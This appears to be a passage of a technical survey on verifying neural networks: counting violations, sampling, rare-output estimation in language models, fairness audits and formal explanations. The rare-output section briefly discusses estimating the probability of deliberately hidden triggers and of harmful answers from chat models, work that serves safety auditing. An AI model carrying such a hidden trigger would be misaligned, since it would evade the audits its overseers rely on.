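The published exact counts contain errors too. For one network, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues report that on average 97 percent of the images within four pixels of a test image are adversarial. Elsewhere they report that the share at that distance is at most 3 percent for four of the ten test images, so the average can't be above about 61 percent. This may be only a misprint, but a reader can't tell which figure is wrong without rerunning the count.

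### Counting for ReLU networks

One way to compute the volume of violations for real-valued inputs is to add up the volumes where the property fails under each combination of active and inactive neurons. In the example network, y ≥ 1 covers an area of 0.75 where both neurons are active, 0.25 where only the first is, and 0.25 where only the second is. The total is 1.25 out of 4, which is the same 5/16 as before.

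Larger networks have too many combinations for this, and each volume is hard to compute when there are many inputs. Zhang, Ge and Ma report that one exact method works very efficiently at around 10 dimensions but can run out of memory with slightly more. Estimation tools can handle dozens of dimensions.

*The #DNN-Verification Problem*, by Luca Marzari and colleagues at the University of Verona, uses an ordinary verifier instead. The verifier checks whether any input in a region breaks the property and whether any input satisfies it. The whole region counts as safe if no input breaks the property, and as unsafe if none satisfies it. Otherwise, the method splits the region and repeats the checks on each part.

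In the nine-point version of the example, splitting by x1 shows that all three inputs with x1 = -1 are safe and all three with x1 = 1 are unsafe. Only x1 = 0 needs another split, which finds two more unsafe inputs, for a total of 5.

The splitting continues wherever safe and unsafe inputs meet, so the method must cover that boundary with tiny regions. If each input's range is divided into 100 steps, the boundary might pass through about 100 grid cells for a network with two inputs, but 100 million for one with five. In the experiments, the exact method took about 3.3 hours on networks with two inputs and 64 hidden neurons. With five inputs, it hadn't finished after 24 hours.

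Marzari and colleagues therefore added an approximate method, CountingProVe. It samples violations and splits the region so that about half of them fall on each side. Then it picks one side at random and repeats until the region is small enough to count its violations exactly. After s splits, it multiplies that count by 2^s.

Each violation has a 1/2^s chance of remaining after the random choices, so the estimate is correct on average, however unevenly the splits divide the violations. CountingProVe then divides the estimate by 2^β. By Markov's inequality, the result exceeds the true count with probability at most 2^(-β). If the process runs t times, the smallest result is too high with probability at most 2^(-βt). With β = 0.02 and t = 350, this is 2^(-7), or about 0.8 percent. Counting safe inputs in the same way gives an upper bound on violations.

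On ACAS Xu property 2, CountingProVe took about four hours per network. It put one network's violation rate between 0.45 and 5.01 percent and another's between 2.35 and 5.22 percent. These intervals overlap, so they don't show which network is safer.

### When random sampling is enough

A much simpler method is to run the network on random inputs and count how often it breaks the property. By Hoeffding's inequality, about 12,000 random samples give an interval 3 percentage points wide with 99 percent confidence, regardless of the network or how many inputs it has. This takes less than a second for an ACAS Xu network. CountingProVe's guarantee is also only probabilistic, so running it for four hours gained almost nothing over sampling here.

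Finding violations by random sampling takes many samples when violations are rare. If a random input violates the property with probability p, then the probability that n random inputs include no violation is (1 - p)^n, or about e^(-pn). The table shows roughly how many samples various goals require.

| Goal | p = 10^-3 | p = 10^-9 |
|---|---|---|
| See at least one violation, with 95% probability | 3,000 | 3 billion |
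| Estimate p within a factor of 1.8, with 80% probability | 6,000 | 6 billion |
| Estimate p within 10%, with 95% probability | 380,000 | 380 billion |

At a million inputs per second, 3 billion samples take 50 minutes and 380 billion take more than four days. Sampling is therefore practical even for an event of probability 10^-9 if the network is small. But if exactly one of 2^66 census records were bad, sampling would take about 7 million years to find it with 95 percent probability.

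High-dimensional problems often produce such tiny probabilities. Zhang, Ge and Ma call this the curse of dimensionality. For example, the largest ball that fits inside a cube fills 79 percent of it in two dimensions, 0.25 percent in ten and about 0.0000025 percent in twenty.

Counting with a SAT solver has an advantage here because NPAQ's running time barely depended on how many solutions a formula had. But every nonzero rate in its published results was at least 0.15 percent, so about 4,000 random inputs would have given an estimate with the same guarantee. Baluta and colleagues later used sampling in their tool PROVERO, which tests random inputs until it can determine, with a chosen confidence, whether the violation rate is below a threshold.

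Counting is therefore worth the computation mainly when violations are too rare to find by sampling, or when an auditor needs an exact number. For example, a hidden trigger might affect one input in 10^15, but so far solvers can find and count such inputs only in small networks.

### Estimating rare outputs of language models

For language models, researchers have tried to estimate the probabilities of rare events without proof. In *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, Wu and Hilton (2024) studied transformers with one, two and four layers. They generated random prompts from eight simple distributions, such as strings of English words, and estimated the probability that the model's top prediction would be a particular token. They chose tokens for which this probability was between 10^-9 and 10^-5.

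Each method could run the model 2^16 times (about 65,000), which is too few to see most of these events by chance. The reference probabilities came from running each model on 2^32 random prompts (about 4.3 billion). Even then, the rarest tokens appeared only about four times, so their reference probabilities are rough.

Importance sampling did best. It draws inputs from a distribution in which the event is common, then weights each one to correct for the change. In the example network, y exceeds 1.998 on about 0.05 percent of the square, always with x1 above 0.998. If x1 is drawn only from that strip, which is a thousandth of the square, y exceeds 1.998 for about half of the samples, so a few hundred are enough for a good estimate. Multiplying that half by one thousandth gives the 0.05 percent. If the strip missed part of the region where y is high, the estimate would usually be too low,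 and nothing would reveal the error.

The alternative, activation extrapolation, does not require finding an input that produces the event. One version runs the model on n prompts, records the activations just before the output, and splits each into two parts. It then combines parts from different prompts as if they were independent, which gives n^2 artificial activations, and counts how many would produce the token. It performed worse than importance sampling but better than plain sampling.

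Wu and Hilton still see a case for such methods. If a model computed a cryptographic hash of its input, no feasible search would find an input with a particular hash, but treating the output as random would immediately give the probability of that hash. A deliberately hidden trigger would be similarly hard to find by search, but in that case the assumption of randomness might be badly wrong.

Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, found that importance sampling often estimates a probability of zero for the rarest tokens because it never finds a prompt that produces them. Their method breaks one rare event into a series of more common ones. If each of nine steps has probability 1/10 given the previous step, the whole event has probability 10^-9. The method works on the model's activations and assumes they follow a particular distribution,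 so the estimate is biased if they fit that distribution poorly.

On the same kind of small transformers, this method often beat activation extrapolation when overestimates and underestimates were treated as equally bad. When underestimates were treated as much worse, activation extrapolation could do better because it tended to overestimate. A safety auditor might reasonably prefer that bias, but it doesn't guarantee that the estimate is an upper bound.

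Both studies concern a single token of output. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) studied complete answers from five open chat models. They fixed the prompt and measured the randomness in the model's answers, so their probabilities are not violation rates over inputs. Llama-3.1-8B gave a harmful answer to 1.6 percent of 313 harmful requests when it always chose the most likely token. With 10,000 random answers per request, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74 percent of the requests.

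Estimating how often a model gives harmful answers can take fewer samples if its activations are altered to make those answers more common and the results are then reweighted, as in importance sampling. This method matched the estimates from plain sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer answers, and 500 answers were enough to estimate probabilities of around 10^-4.

Another language model judged which answers were harmful, and its mistakes matter because harmful answers are rare. If it wrongly flagged one harmless answer in 10,000, 63 percent of requests would appear to produce at least one harmful answer in 10,000 tries, even if the tested model never gave any. The estimates also apply only to the exact wording tested. Angell and colleagues found that ordinary rewording could change the probability of a harmful answer by several orders of magnitude.

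## Counting in probabilistic models and fairness audits

NPAQ's fairness counts gave every combination of features equal weight. Weighted counting can give more weight to realistic combinations, but it requires a distribution over inputs. If that distribution does not match the real population, even an exact count may be wrong about the population.

### Bayesian networks as weighted formulas

A Bayesian network is a common way to write down such a distribution. It is a graph with one node per variable and arrows for direct dependence. Each variable has a table giving its probabilities for every combination of values of the variables that point to it.

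Take two true/false variables for loan applicants, G (belongs to a minority group) and D (has a degree), with an arrow from G to D:

- G is true with probability 0.3
- D is true with probability 0.4 if G is true, and 0.7 if G is false

Weighted counting gives each variable a fixed weight, so it can't directly express a probability for D that depends on G. The translation therefore adds a variable t1 with probability 0.4 and a variable t2 with probability 0.7. The formula requires D to equal t1 if G is true and t2 if G is false. D gets weight 1 whether it is true or false, because G, t1 and t2 already determine its value.

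The probability that an applicant has a degree is the weighted count of the solutions in which D is true. If G is also true, t1 must be true, so these solutions have a total weight of 0.3 × 0.4 = 0.12. If G is false, t2 must be true, which adds 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49 and brings the weighted count to 0.61. Dividing 0.12 by 0.61 gives the probability that an applicant with a degree belongs to the group, about 0.20.

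Exact inference in Bayesian networks is #P-complete, as Zhang and colleagues note, but it is often manageable in the networks people build. Four of the six counters that Shaw and Meel tested solved all 29 Bayesian network formulas, whereas none solved all of the formulas from NPAQ.

### Compiling a formula once

An auditor usually has many questions about the same classifier. Knowledge compilation translates a formula once into a circuit on which each later question takes little computation to answer. For the formula "D is true", the circuit is (G and t1) or (not G and t2).

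The parts joined by "and" share no variables, so their weights multiply. The parts joined by "or" can't both be true, so their weights add. Counting therefore takes a single pass through the circuit. If the group's share of applicants rises from 0.3 to 0.5, another pass gives 0.5 × 0.4 + 0.5 × 0.7 = 0.55, without a new search. Circuits of this kind are in deterministic decomposable negation normal form (d-DNNF), and binary decision diagrams are a special case.

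The circuit may be too large to build. Shaw and Meel found that compilation-based counters tend to be slower on formulas with high treewidth, a measure of how far the connections between variables are from forming a tree. The Bayesian network formulas had an average treewidth of about 16. On the neural network formulas, the program that estimates treewidth timed out.

In 2018, Andy Shih, Arthur Choi and Adnan Darwiche used compilation to audit Bayesian network classifiers, which accept an input when the probability of some class, given that input, reaches a threshold. They compiled each classifier's accept/reject function into a decision diagram that makes the same decision on every input.

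For example, suppose half of all borrowers repay. Each of three favourable features is present in 80 percent of those who repay and 20 percent of those who don't, independently of the others. Each present feature multiplies the odds of repayment by 4, and each absent one divides them by 4. The probability of repayment is at least 0.5 if two or more features are present, and below 0.5 otherwise. The diagram needs to represent only that rule. An auditor can use the diagram to check whether gaining a favourable feature ever turns an acceptance into a rejection, or to explain a particular decision.

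### Demographic parity and FairSquare

Demographic parity requires a classifier to accept people from different groups at similar rates. One measure is the difference P(accepted | group A) - P(accepted | group B), which is zero under perfect parity. If a lender accepts exactly the applicants who have a degree, the network above gives a difference of 0.7 - 0.4 = 0.3, even though the lender does not use group membership.

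Other audits use the ratio, here 0.4/0.7 = 0.57, and require it to reach a threshold, often 0.8. The two measures can give different verdicts. For example, acceptance rates of 1 and 2 percent differ by only one percentage point, but their ratio is 0.5.

Albarghouthi, D’Antoni and colleagues (2017), in *FairSquare*, set out to prove or disprove fairness with an SMT solver. Their tool takes a decision program and a population model, which is a second program that generates random people. It then works as follows:

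1. Translate both programs into one formula over the real numbers.
2. Use the solver to find a box of inputs on which, say, a member of the protected group gets hired.
3. Compute the probability of the box and add it to a running total, which is a lower bound on the probability of that event.
4. Find boxes where the event doesn't happen, which gives an upper bound.
5. Repeat until the bounds settle whether the ratio is high enough.

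If one group's acceptance rate is between 0.40 and 0.42 and the other's is between 0.45 and 0.47, the ratio of the first rate to the second is at least 0.40/0.47, or about 0.85. The tool can therefore prove that the ratio exceeds 0.8 without computing the exact rates.

In the paper's example, a program hires anyone from a top-five college and anyone whose years of experience minus college rank exceeds -5. Members of the protected group tend to come from colleges ranked five places lower. The program ignores ethnicity, but under this population model it hires about 9 percent of the protected group and 19 percent of everyone else. Multiplying experience by 5 in the second rule raises the ratio of the two hiring rates from about 0.48 to 0.95, above the required 0.9. It also raises the hiring rate to over 80 percent in both groups, so an employer with few vacancies couldn't use this fix.

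The main experiment used classifiers trained on Adult, a widely used set of income records. Albarghouthi and colleagues counted a classifier as fair if it predicted high income for women at more than 0.85 times the rate for men. They tested each of 13 classifiers under three population models, with a 15-minute limit. FairSquare solved 32 of the 39 problems, proving 21 fair and 11 unfair. Its times ranged from under 2 seconds for a decision tree with four conditions to almost 12 minutes for one with 44. The largest neural network had three inputs and two hidden neurons, and FairSquare timed out on it under every population model.

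*Probabilistic Verification of Fairness Properties via Concentration* (2018) introduced VeriFair, Osbert Bastani and colleagues' tool, which uses random sampling instead. VeriFair settled all 39 problems within 200 seconds each, with an error probability of at most 10^-10, and agreed with every definite answer from FairSquare. It also handled a sketch classifier and a random sketch generator that together have over 16 million parameters, though it timed out at one fairness threshold. As with the violation rates in the previous section, an exact method gained little over sampling.

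### Justicia

*Justicia* (Ghosh, Basu and Meel, 2021) uses stochastic SAT, an extension of SAT in which some variables are random and the solver chooses values for the others. The solver finds the values that make the formula most likely to be satisfied and returns that probability.

Ghosh and colleagues use a decision tree for health insurance as their running example. It accepts fit people whose income passes a low threshold, and less fit people whose income passes a high one. Among people under 40, 82 percent are fit, 88 percent pass the low threshold and 1 percent pass the high one. Treating fitness and income as independent within the age group gives an acceptance probability of 0.82 × 0.88 + 0.18 × 0.01 = 0.72. For people over 40, they report 0.18. The two probabilities differ by 0.54 and their ratio is 0.25, although the tree never uses age.

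Several protected attributes together can define many groups. Justicia can have the solver find the group with the highest acceptance probability, and separately the one with the highest rejection probability, instead of counting each group. But as published, this shortcut uses one probability per feature for the whole population. Both age groups in the insurance example would then get 0.41 × 0.93 + 0.59 × 0.09 = 0.43, and the computed gap would be zero. Counting each group separately avoids this problem.

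Ghosh and colleagues compared Justicia, FairSquare and VeriFair on decision trees and logistic regression, which accepts people when a weighted sum of their features is high enough. The four datasets were Adult, COMPAS (criminal reoffending), Titanic (passenger survival) and Ricci (firefighters' promotion exams). Justicia took at most 1 second on each of the eight classifiers, while VeriFair took between 0.8 and 296 seconds. FairSquare timed out after 15 minutes on five of the eight. Justicia doesn't cover deep networks, which the paper leaves to future work.

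Justicia was also used to test reweighing, which tries to remove bias by giving some training records more weight than others. In the table, a higher ratio and a lower difference mean a fairer result.

| Classifier | Dataset and attribute | Ratio before | Ratio after | Difference before | Difference after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | Adult, race | 0.23 | 0.85 | 0.09 | 0.01 |
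| Logistic regression | Adult, sex | 0.03 | 0.61 | 0.16 | 0.04 |
| Logistic regression | COMPAS, race | 0.34 | 0.36 | 0.39 | 0.33 |
| Logistic regression | COMPAS, sex | 0.48 | 0.80 | 0.23 | 0.09 |
| Decision tree | Adult, race | 0.82 | 0.60 | 0.02 | 0.05 |
| Decision tree | Adult, sex | 0.00 | 0.73 | 0.14 | 0.05 |
| Decision tree | COMPAS, race | 0.61 | 0.58 | 0.18 | 0.17 |
| Decision tree | COMPAS, sex | 0.94 | 0.78 | 0.02 | 0.09 |

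Reweighing helped logistic regression every time but lowered the ratio for three of the four decision trees. The choice of measure can also reverse a comparison. Before reweighing, logistic regression looks less fair for race on Adult than for sex on COMPAS when measured by the ratio, but fairer when measured by the difference.

On the Adult dataset, the ratio of the lowest group acceptance rate to the highest fell from about 0.9 with five racial groups to about 0.3 with 40 groups defined by race, sex and age. Ghosh and colleagues interpret this as compounded discrimination, which may be right, but dividing groups more finely can never raise the ratio. A group's acceptance rate is an average over its subgroups, so the lowest subgroup rate can't be above the lowest group rate, and the highest subgroup rate can't be below the highest group rate.

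### Continuous inputs

Justicia has to divide a continuous feature such as income into ranges. Weighted model integration avoids this by extending weighted counting to formulas that mix true/false variables with real-valued ones. For each combination of truth values that satisfies the formula, it integrates a probability density over the matching region, then adds the results.

In the example network, y is at least 1 on 5/16 of the input square, or 31 percent. Suppose x2 is still uniform but x1 tends to be large, with density (1 + x1)/2. The probability that y is at least 1 then has three parts:

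- both neurons active: 1/3
- only the first active: 3/32
- only the second active: 3/32

The total is 25/48, or 52 percent. The violation rate for the property y < 1 has gone up by two thirds, even though the network hasn't changed.

In *Probabilistic ML Verification via Weighted Model Integration*, Morettin, Passerini and Sebastiani (2024) propose weighted model integration as a single framework for probabilistic verification. A specification consists of an input distribution, a condition on the inputs, a condition on the outputs and a minimum probability k. The verifier checks whether the output condition holds with probability at least k, given that the input condition holds. This formulation covers fairness, robustness to noise and agreement between two models. The input distribution can itself be a trained model.

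The demonstration used a network with two hidden layers of 8 neurons that predicts whether someone earns over $35,000 from their hours, experience and hourly wage. The network was about 90 percent accurate on synthetic data. A higher value of any feature should mean a higher score, but a version trained on unbiased data violated this rule for one of the three features on 20 percent of the input space. When the training data penalised women's wages, the network's demographic parity got much worse as its accuracy improved, although sex was not one of its inputs.

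The largest network in Morettin and colleagues' experiments had three inputs and three hidden layers of 32 neurons. They measured how likely the prediction was to change in a box around each of 100 test points. At a radius of 0.2, the 12 points where this probability exceeded 10 percent took an average of 84 minutes each. Dividing the problem into parts and starting with the most promising ones reduced this to 46 minutes. As with exact volumes, computation time grows with the number of regions and inputs, and they leave faster integration to future work.

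Faster methods approximate the regions with boxes, as FairSquare does. *Probabilistic Verification of Neural Networks using Branch and Bound* (Boetius, Leue and Sutter, 2024) replaces the SMT solver with bound propagation on many boxes at once, and splits the most probable unsettled boxes first. According to the paper's January 2025 version, the tool takes under a minute on problems that FairSquare can't solve in 15 minutes. On an ACAS Xu robustness study, it averaged 21 seconds, compared with 33 minutes for an earlier tool. Its bounds are guaranteed in exact arithmetic, but the paper doesn't account for rounding errors.

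*NNV3* (2026) takes a statistical approach to probabilistic verification. It trains a simpler model to imitate the network, then uses the imitation errors on a separate set of inputs to choose a margin that should cover the error on a new input. The guarantee holds only if new inputs come from the same distribution as that set.

### How far verdicts depend on the assumed distribution

The FairSquare experiment also directly tests this dependence, because it used the same classifiers with different population models. One model treated all features as independent. Another was a Bayesian network, and the third added an inequality between two of that network's variables. All three came from the same dataset.

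FairSquare reached a definite verdict on 11 classifiers under both the independent model and the first Bayesian network. It proved all 11 fair under the independent model and 6 of them unfair under the Bayesian network. In VeriFair's results, all 13 classifiers were fair under the independent model, and 7 were unfair under each Bayesian network. Adding the inequality changed no verdicts, so the correlations between features caused the change from fair to unfair.

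If the population model omits the arrow from G to D, every applicant has a degree with probability 0.61, regardless of G. For the lender who accepts everyone with a degree, the difference in acceptance rates then falls from 0.3 to zero, and an exact solver will prove the lender fair. In a model where the protected attribute is independent of the other features, any classifier that doesn't use that attribute will pass.

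The same problem may explain a strange result in the Justicia paper. On the insurance tree, whose true ratio is 0.26, FairSquare and VeriFair both gave 0.99. The two tools use very different methods, so the more likely cause is a population model that left out the link between age and the other features, though Ghosh and colleagues count the result as inaccuracy. AIF360, a toolkit that measures acceptance rates directly from a dataset, gave 0.25, the same as Justicia.

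These comparisons involve large changes to the distribution and don't measure how small a change would reverse a verdict. Near a threshold, ordinary sampling error can reverse it. Suppose the lender's auditor surveys 200 people in the minority group and finds that 60 percent have a degree, compared with a known 70 percent of other applicants. The ratio is 0.86, which passes a threshold of 0.85. But the 95 percent confidence interval for the survey runs from about 53 to 67 percent, so the ratio could be anywhere from 0.76 to 0.95, and exact counting doesn't narrow that range.

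An auditor can at least repeat the calculation for a range of plausible distributions, which takes little compute once the classifier has been compiled into a circuit. A developer who wants to pass the audit shouldn't choose the distribution. Albarghouthi and colleagues suggest that governing bodies could issue the population models that organisations must use to prove their programs fair.

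## Explanations and circuits with solver guarantees

Acceptance rates describe how a classifier treats a population, but a rejected applicant usually wants to know the reason for one decision. Solvers can provide a precise kind of reason by finding features that were enough to force the decision. Researchers now use similar methods to find which neurons inside a network produce a behaviour.

### Features that force a decision

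An abductive explanation is a minimal set of input features whose current values force the decision, whatever values the other features take. *Explainability is NOT a Game* (2023) describes it as an answer to the question "why this prediction?"

Suppose a lender approves anyone who has a sufficient income and either a steady job or a guarantor. One applicant has all three, and the lender approves. The deletion algorithm frees one feature at a time and asks a solver whether the decision can now change:

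1. Free the income. The solver finds a counterexample, an applicant with a job and a guarantor but too little income, so the income stays fixed.
2. Free the job. Income and a guarantor are enough for approval, so the solver answers unsat and the job remains free.
3. Free the guarantor as well. An applicant with neither a job nor a guarantor gets rejected, so the guarantor stays fixed.

The explanation is {income, guarantor}. If the algorithm had tried dropping the guarantor before the job, it would have returned {income, job}, which is equally correct.

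A contrastive explanation is a minimal set of features that can change the decision when the rest stay fixed. The example has two, {income} and {job, guarantor}. Every abductive explanation must share a feature with every contrastive one, because otherwise the decision could change while all the features that supposedly force it stayed fixed. *Interpretable and Explainable Surrogate Modeling for Simulations* states that the explanations of each kind are exactly the minimal hitting sets of the other kind. In the example, the minimal sets with at least one feature from each of {income} and {job, guarantor} are {income, job} and {income, guarantor}, which are the two abductive explanations.

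This duality gives a way to find the *smallest* abductive explanation. The algorithm proposes the smallest set that shares an element with every contrastive set found so far, then uses the solver to check whether the proposed set forces the decision. If it doesn't, the counterexample gives another contrastive set, and the algorithm repeats.

### From 20 hidden neurons to image classifiers

In *Abduction-Based Explanations for Machine Learning Models*, Ignatiev, Narodytska and Marques-Silva (2018) tested both algorithms on 12 datasets with 9 to 32 features, using networks with one hidden layer of 10 to 20 neurons. With a MILP solver, the deletion algorithm took less than a second on average, but its explanations kept about 60 percent of the features. The solver found the smallest explanations within the time limit on nine datasets. On those datasets, the smallest explanations kept 53 percent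 of the features, compared with 58 percent for deletion, and took up to about 50 times as long to find.

In one experiment, four networks trained to predict a US representative's party from 16 votes had four different abductive explanations for the same voting record. An abductive explanation describes one particular network, so an auditor can't reuse it after retraining.

For images, the explanation depends heavily on the order in which the algorithm frees pixels. On networks that distinguish two handwritten digits, the algorithm went from the top left corner to the bottom right, so it freed the top of the image and kept the bottom. Ignatiev and colleagues concede that the resulting explanation is logically correct but may not satisfy some users, because it gives no reasonable hint of why the network chose that digit. Freeing the pixels far from the centre first was one way to get more natural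 explanations.

These explanations allow the free features to take any value. *VeriX* (Wu, Wu and Barrett, 2022) instead lets each free pixel change by at most ε. On a digit classifier with 20 hidden neurons and ε of 5 percent, its explanations contained 181 of 784 pixels on average and took about three minutes each. On a small convolutional traffic-sign classifier with ε of 0.5 percent, they contained 357 of 1,024 pixels on average and took 14 minutes each.

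Some of the pixels in these explanations are blank background. To recognise a 2, for instance, the network may need the left side of the image to be empty, because a stroke there could make it a 0. The explanation also depends heavily on ε. For one image of a 0, the explanation needed no pixels when ε was 1 percent, because the network was locally robust at that radius.

VeriX's explanations were smaller than those of Anchors, a popular tool that selects image segments without a formal guarantee. Wu and colleagues tested Anchors by keeping its chosen segments and replacing the rest with parts of other images. After 1,000 replacements per image, only 37 of 100 digit explanations and 15 of 100 traffic-sign explanations still held, so the segments often weren't enough to determine the network's decision. The comparison favours VeriX, however, because its own guarantee covers only small changes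 to the other pixels.

*Better Verified Explanations with Applications to Incorrectness and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2024) introduces VeriX+, a faster version of VeriX that frees many pixels at once. If the verifier proves that the decision can't change, one round of queries is enough for the whole batch. Otherwise the tool splits the batch in half. VeriX+ also uses bound propagation to estimate which pixels matter least and frees those first.

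| Network | Pixels kept, VeriX | Pixels kept, VeriX+ | Seconds, VeriX | Seconds, VeriX+ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, fully connected | 187 | 180 | 92 | 28 |
| Digits, convolutional | 106 | 101 | 439 | 42 |
| Traffic signs, convolutional | 569 | 356 | 1,898 | 251 |
| CIFAR-10, convolutional | 665 | 554 | 1,617 | 371 |

A set of 554 pixels is more than half of a CIFAR-10 image, so a "minimal" explanation can still be long and hard to understand. Wu, Li and colleagues leave for future work whether the explanations are useful to people. They did find that an explanation's size is useful even if nobody reads the explanation, because a large one is a warning sign that the prediction may be wrong. On one digit classifier, explanations averaged 177 pixels for correct predictions and 399 for incorrect ones.

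Larger networks can be explained if the explanation doesn't have to be minimal. Wu and colleagues used bound propagation alone to explain the predictions of a traffic-sign network with 106,416 ReLUs in about 2.4 hours per image. When the verifier can't determine whether a pixel matters, the pixel stays in the explanation. The explanation still forces the decision, but it may be much larger than necessary. On the small digit classifier, bound propagation alone kept 331 pixels on average instead of 181.

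### When the explainer is wrong

A formal explainer is only as reliable as the verifier it calls. If the verifier misses a counterexample and wrongly returns unsat, the algorithm drops a feature that matters, and the explanation no longer guarantees the decision. The error is hard to notice because an explanation with fewer features looks better.

It is easy to check that each feature in an explanation is necessary, because a complete verifier supplies a counterexample for every feature that the deletion algorithm keeps. The claim that the kept features are sufficient rests on unsat answers, so it needs a certificate. A certificate for the last successful deletion is enough, because that deletion covers all the freed features together. For a classifier with ten labels, that certificate must rule out the other nine labels.

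### The dispute over Shapley values

Many explanation tools give each feature a score instead. Shapley values come from game theory, where they divide a group's winnings among its members. For a classifier, a feature's Shapley value is the change in the expected output when that feature's value is revealed, averaged over every order in which the features could be revealed.

Marques-Silva and colleagues object that these scores can mislead people about which features matter. They call a feature relevant if it appears in at least one abductive explanation, and irrelevant otherwise. A program with two features is enough to show the problem. It outputs a risk level of 1 whenever x1 = 1. When x1 = 0, it outputs 0 if x2 = 1 and 4 if x2 = 0. For the input x1 = x2 = 1, x1 alone forces the output, so x2 is irrelevant. If all four inputs are equally likely, the expected outputs are:

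- neither value known: 1.5
- only x1 known: 1
- only x2 known: 0.5
- both known: 1

Learning x1 first lowers the expected output by 0.5, and learning x1 second raises it by 0.5, so x1 has a Shapley value of 0 even though it forces the output. Learning x2 first lowers the expected output by 1, and learning x2 second changes nothing, so x2 has a Shapley value of -0.5 even though it is irrelevant.

The problem extends beyond programs with unusual numerical outputs. *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) proves that irrelevant features can outrank relevant ones in Boolean functions with any number of variables. *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) counts such cases on several datasets. The scores looked more trustworthy on one dataset, where nearly all the features were relevant.

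A defender of Shapley values could reply that they measure something different. In the example, learning that x2 = 1 lowers the expected risk because it rules out an output of 4. An abductive explanation depends only on which feature values are sufficient for the output, not on such averages. It also treats every combination of feature values as possible, so a feature can count as relevant because of a combination that no real person has.

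This reply seems right about what the scores measure, but it doesn't justify the common practice of reading them as a ranking of what caused a decision. An auditor who wants to keep a fast scoring tool can use a solver to correct its output. *Logic-Based Explainability in Machine Learning* (2022) describes how to compute a formal explanation from an informal one. For example, the solver can check whether the highest-scoring features force the decision, add more if they don't, and then remove any that aren't needed.

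### Circuits with proofs

Researchers in mechanistic interpretability study a network's weights and activations to work out how it computes its outputs. They often look for a circuit, a small part of the network that is responsible for some behaviour. To test a circuit, they replace all activations outside it with constants, such as zero, and compare the resulting outputs with the full network's on sample inputs.

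Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026), in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, use α,β-CROWN to check whether a circuit's outputs can differ from the network's by more than a tolerance δ anywhere in a region of inputs. They place the network and the circuit side by side and give both the same input.

One circuit in the example network keeps only f1 and replaces f2 with 0. Its output differs from the network's by f2 = ReLU(x1 - x2). If each input can change by at most 0.1 from x1 = 0.5 and x2 = 0.9, then x1 - x2 is at most -0.2, so f2 is 0 and the circuit matches the network exactly. If each input can change by up to 0.3, x1 - x2 can reach 0.2, so the circuit fails for a tolerance of 0.1. At x1 = 1 and x2 = -1, the network's entire output comes from f2. A proof that f1 explains the network therefore applies only to the region in the query.

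Hadad and colleagues find circuits by removing one neuron or convolutional filter at a time, as long as the outputs stay within a set tolerance. The table compares circuits found by testing sample inputs with circuits found using a verifier. "Robust" is the share of circuits whose outputs stay within that tolerance over the whole region.

| Dataset | Size, sampling | Robust, sampling | Size, verifier | Time, verifier |
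|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 16.5 | 46.5% | 19.2 | 50 minutes |
| Digits | 12.6 | 19.2% | 15.8 | 10 minutes |
| Traffic signs | 28.9 | 27.6% | 29.6 | 17 minutes |
| Aircraft taxiing | 5.8 | 9.5% | 6.8 | 3 minutes |

All the circuits found with the verifier are robust, because the algorithm accepts only deletions that the verifier has proved safe. On every dataset, more than half of the circuits found by sampling were not robust, although they needed only a few extra components to become robust. However, sampling took less than a second, and these are small vision networks of the kind used in VNN-COMP.

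Deletion can also stop too early. Suppose a network computes x2 by combining x2, x1 and x1 with exclusive-or, so that the two copies of x1 cancel. Removing any one of the three parts gives a wrong answer, so deletion stops, even though both copies of x1 could safely be removed together. Hadad and colleagues prove that this can't happen if adding components to a faithful circuit never makes it unfaithful, and they give conditions that guarantee this property. Under the same conditions, the smallest faithful circuit is a minimum hitting set of the sets of components whose removal breaks every circuit. The same duality holds between abductive and contrastive explanations.

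*Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* extends this kind of check to the smallest GPT-2. An attention head determines how much each token draws on the others. Earlier researchers identified first-layer heads 0.1 and 0.10 as detectors of repeated tokens. On 60 prompts with a repeated name, head 0.10 attended most to the expected token every time, and head 0.1 did so on 36. When the embeddings could change by up to 0.0005, the method certified that the most-attended token would stay the same on all 60 prompts for head 0.10, but on only one for head 0.1.

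This suggests that two heads with the same label behave quite differently. But the method can fail to certify a head even when no counterexample exists, so loose bounds may explain some of the gap. At 0.002, the method certified neither head on any prompt.

### Understanding a model to shorten a proof

*Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross, Agrawal et al., 2024) proves lower bounds on a model's accuracy over all inputs, using an understanding of how the model works to shorten the proofs. Proofs about small regions don't establish how well a model performs overall.

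They trained 151 small transformers to output the largest of four whole numbers between 0 and 63. Each model had one layer, one attention head and about 8,300 parameters. They examined the weights and found that the models attend much more to larger numbers and copy whatever they attend to.

The simplest proof runs the model on all 64^4 sequences, almost 17 million. A shorter proof uses the fact that attention produces a weighted average. Suppose the largest number is 50 and the last is 30. If the model is right when the other numbers are all 10s and when they are all 25s, it is also right when they are a mix of the two. The proof therefore needs to cover only sequences with at most three different numbers, so its length grows with the cube of the vocabulary size.

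Even shorter "sub-cubic" proofs avoid checking all these triples. They use the finding that attention depends mainly on a number's size, group the much smaller numbers together, and use the worst case for each group. Gross and colleagues measured a proof's length by the number of arithmetic operations needed to compute its bound.

| Proof | Operations | Accuracy proved, on average |
|---|---|---|
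| All sequences | 140 trillion | 99.9% |
| Cubic | 34 million | 95.3% |
| Sub-cubic | 2 million | 70.2% |
| Sub-cubic, without one refinement | 2 million | 34.9% |

The refinement in the last row tightens the lower bound on a sum. Suppose one term is 0 when y = 0 and 10 when y = 1, and another is 10 when y = 0 and 0 when y = 1. Their sum is always 10, but adding their separate minimums gives 0. Moving the part of the second term that depends on y into the first before taking the minimums gives the correct minimum of 10. On these models, the refinement doubled the proved accuracy without noticeably lengthening the proof.

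A modern GPU can perform 140 trillion operations in seconds, so nobody needs a shorter proof for a model this small. But with ten input numbers instead of four, the brute-force proof would take over 100 billion times as many operations, while the cubic proof would take about six times as many.

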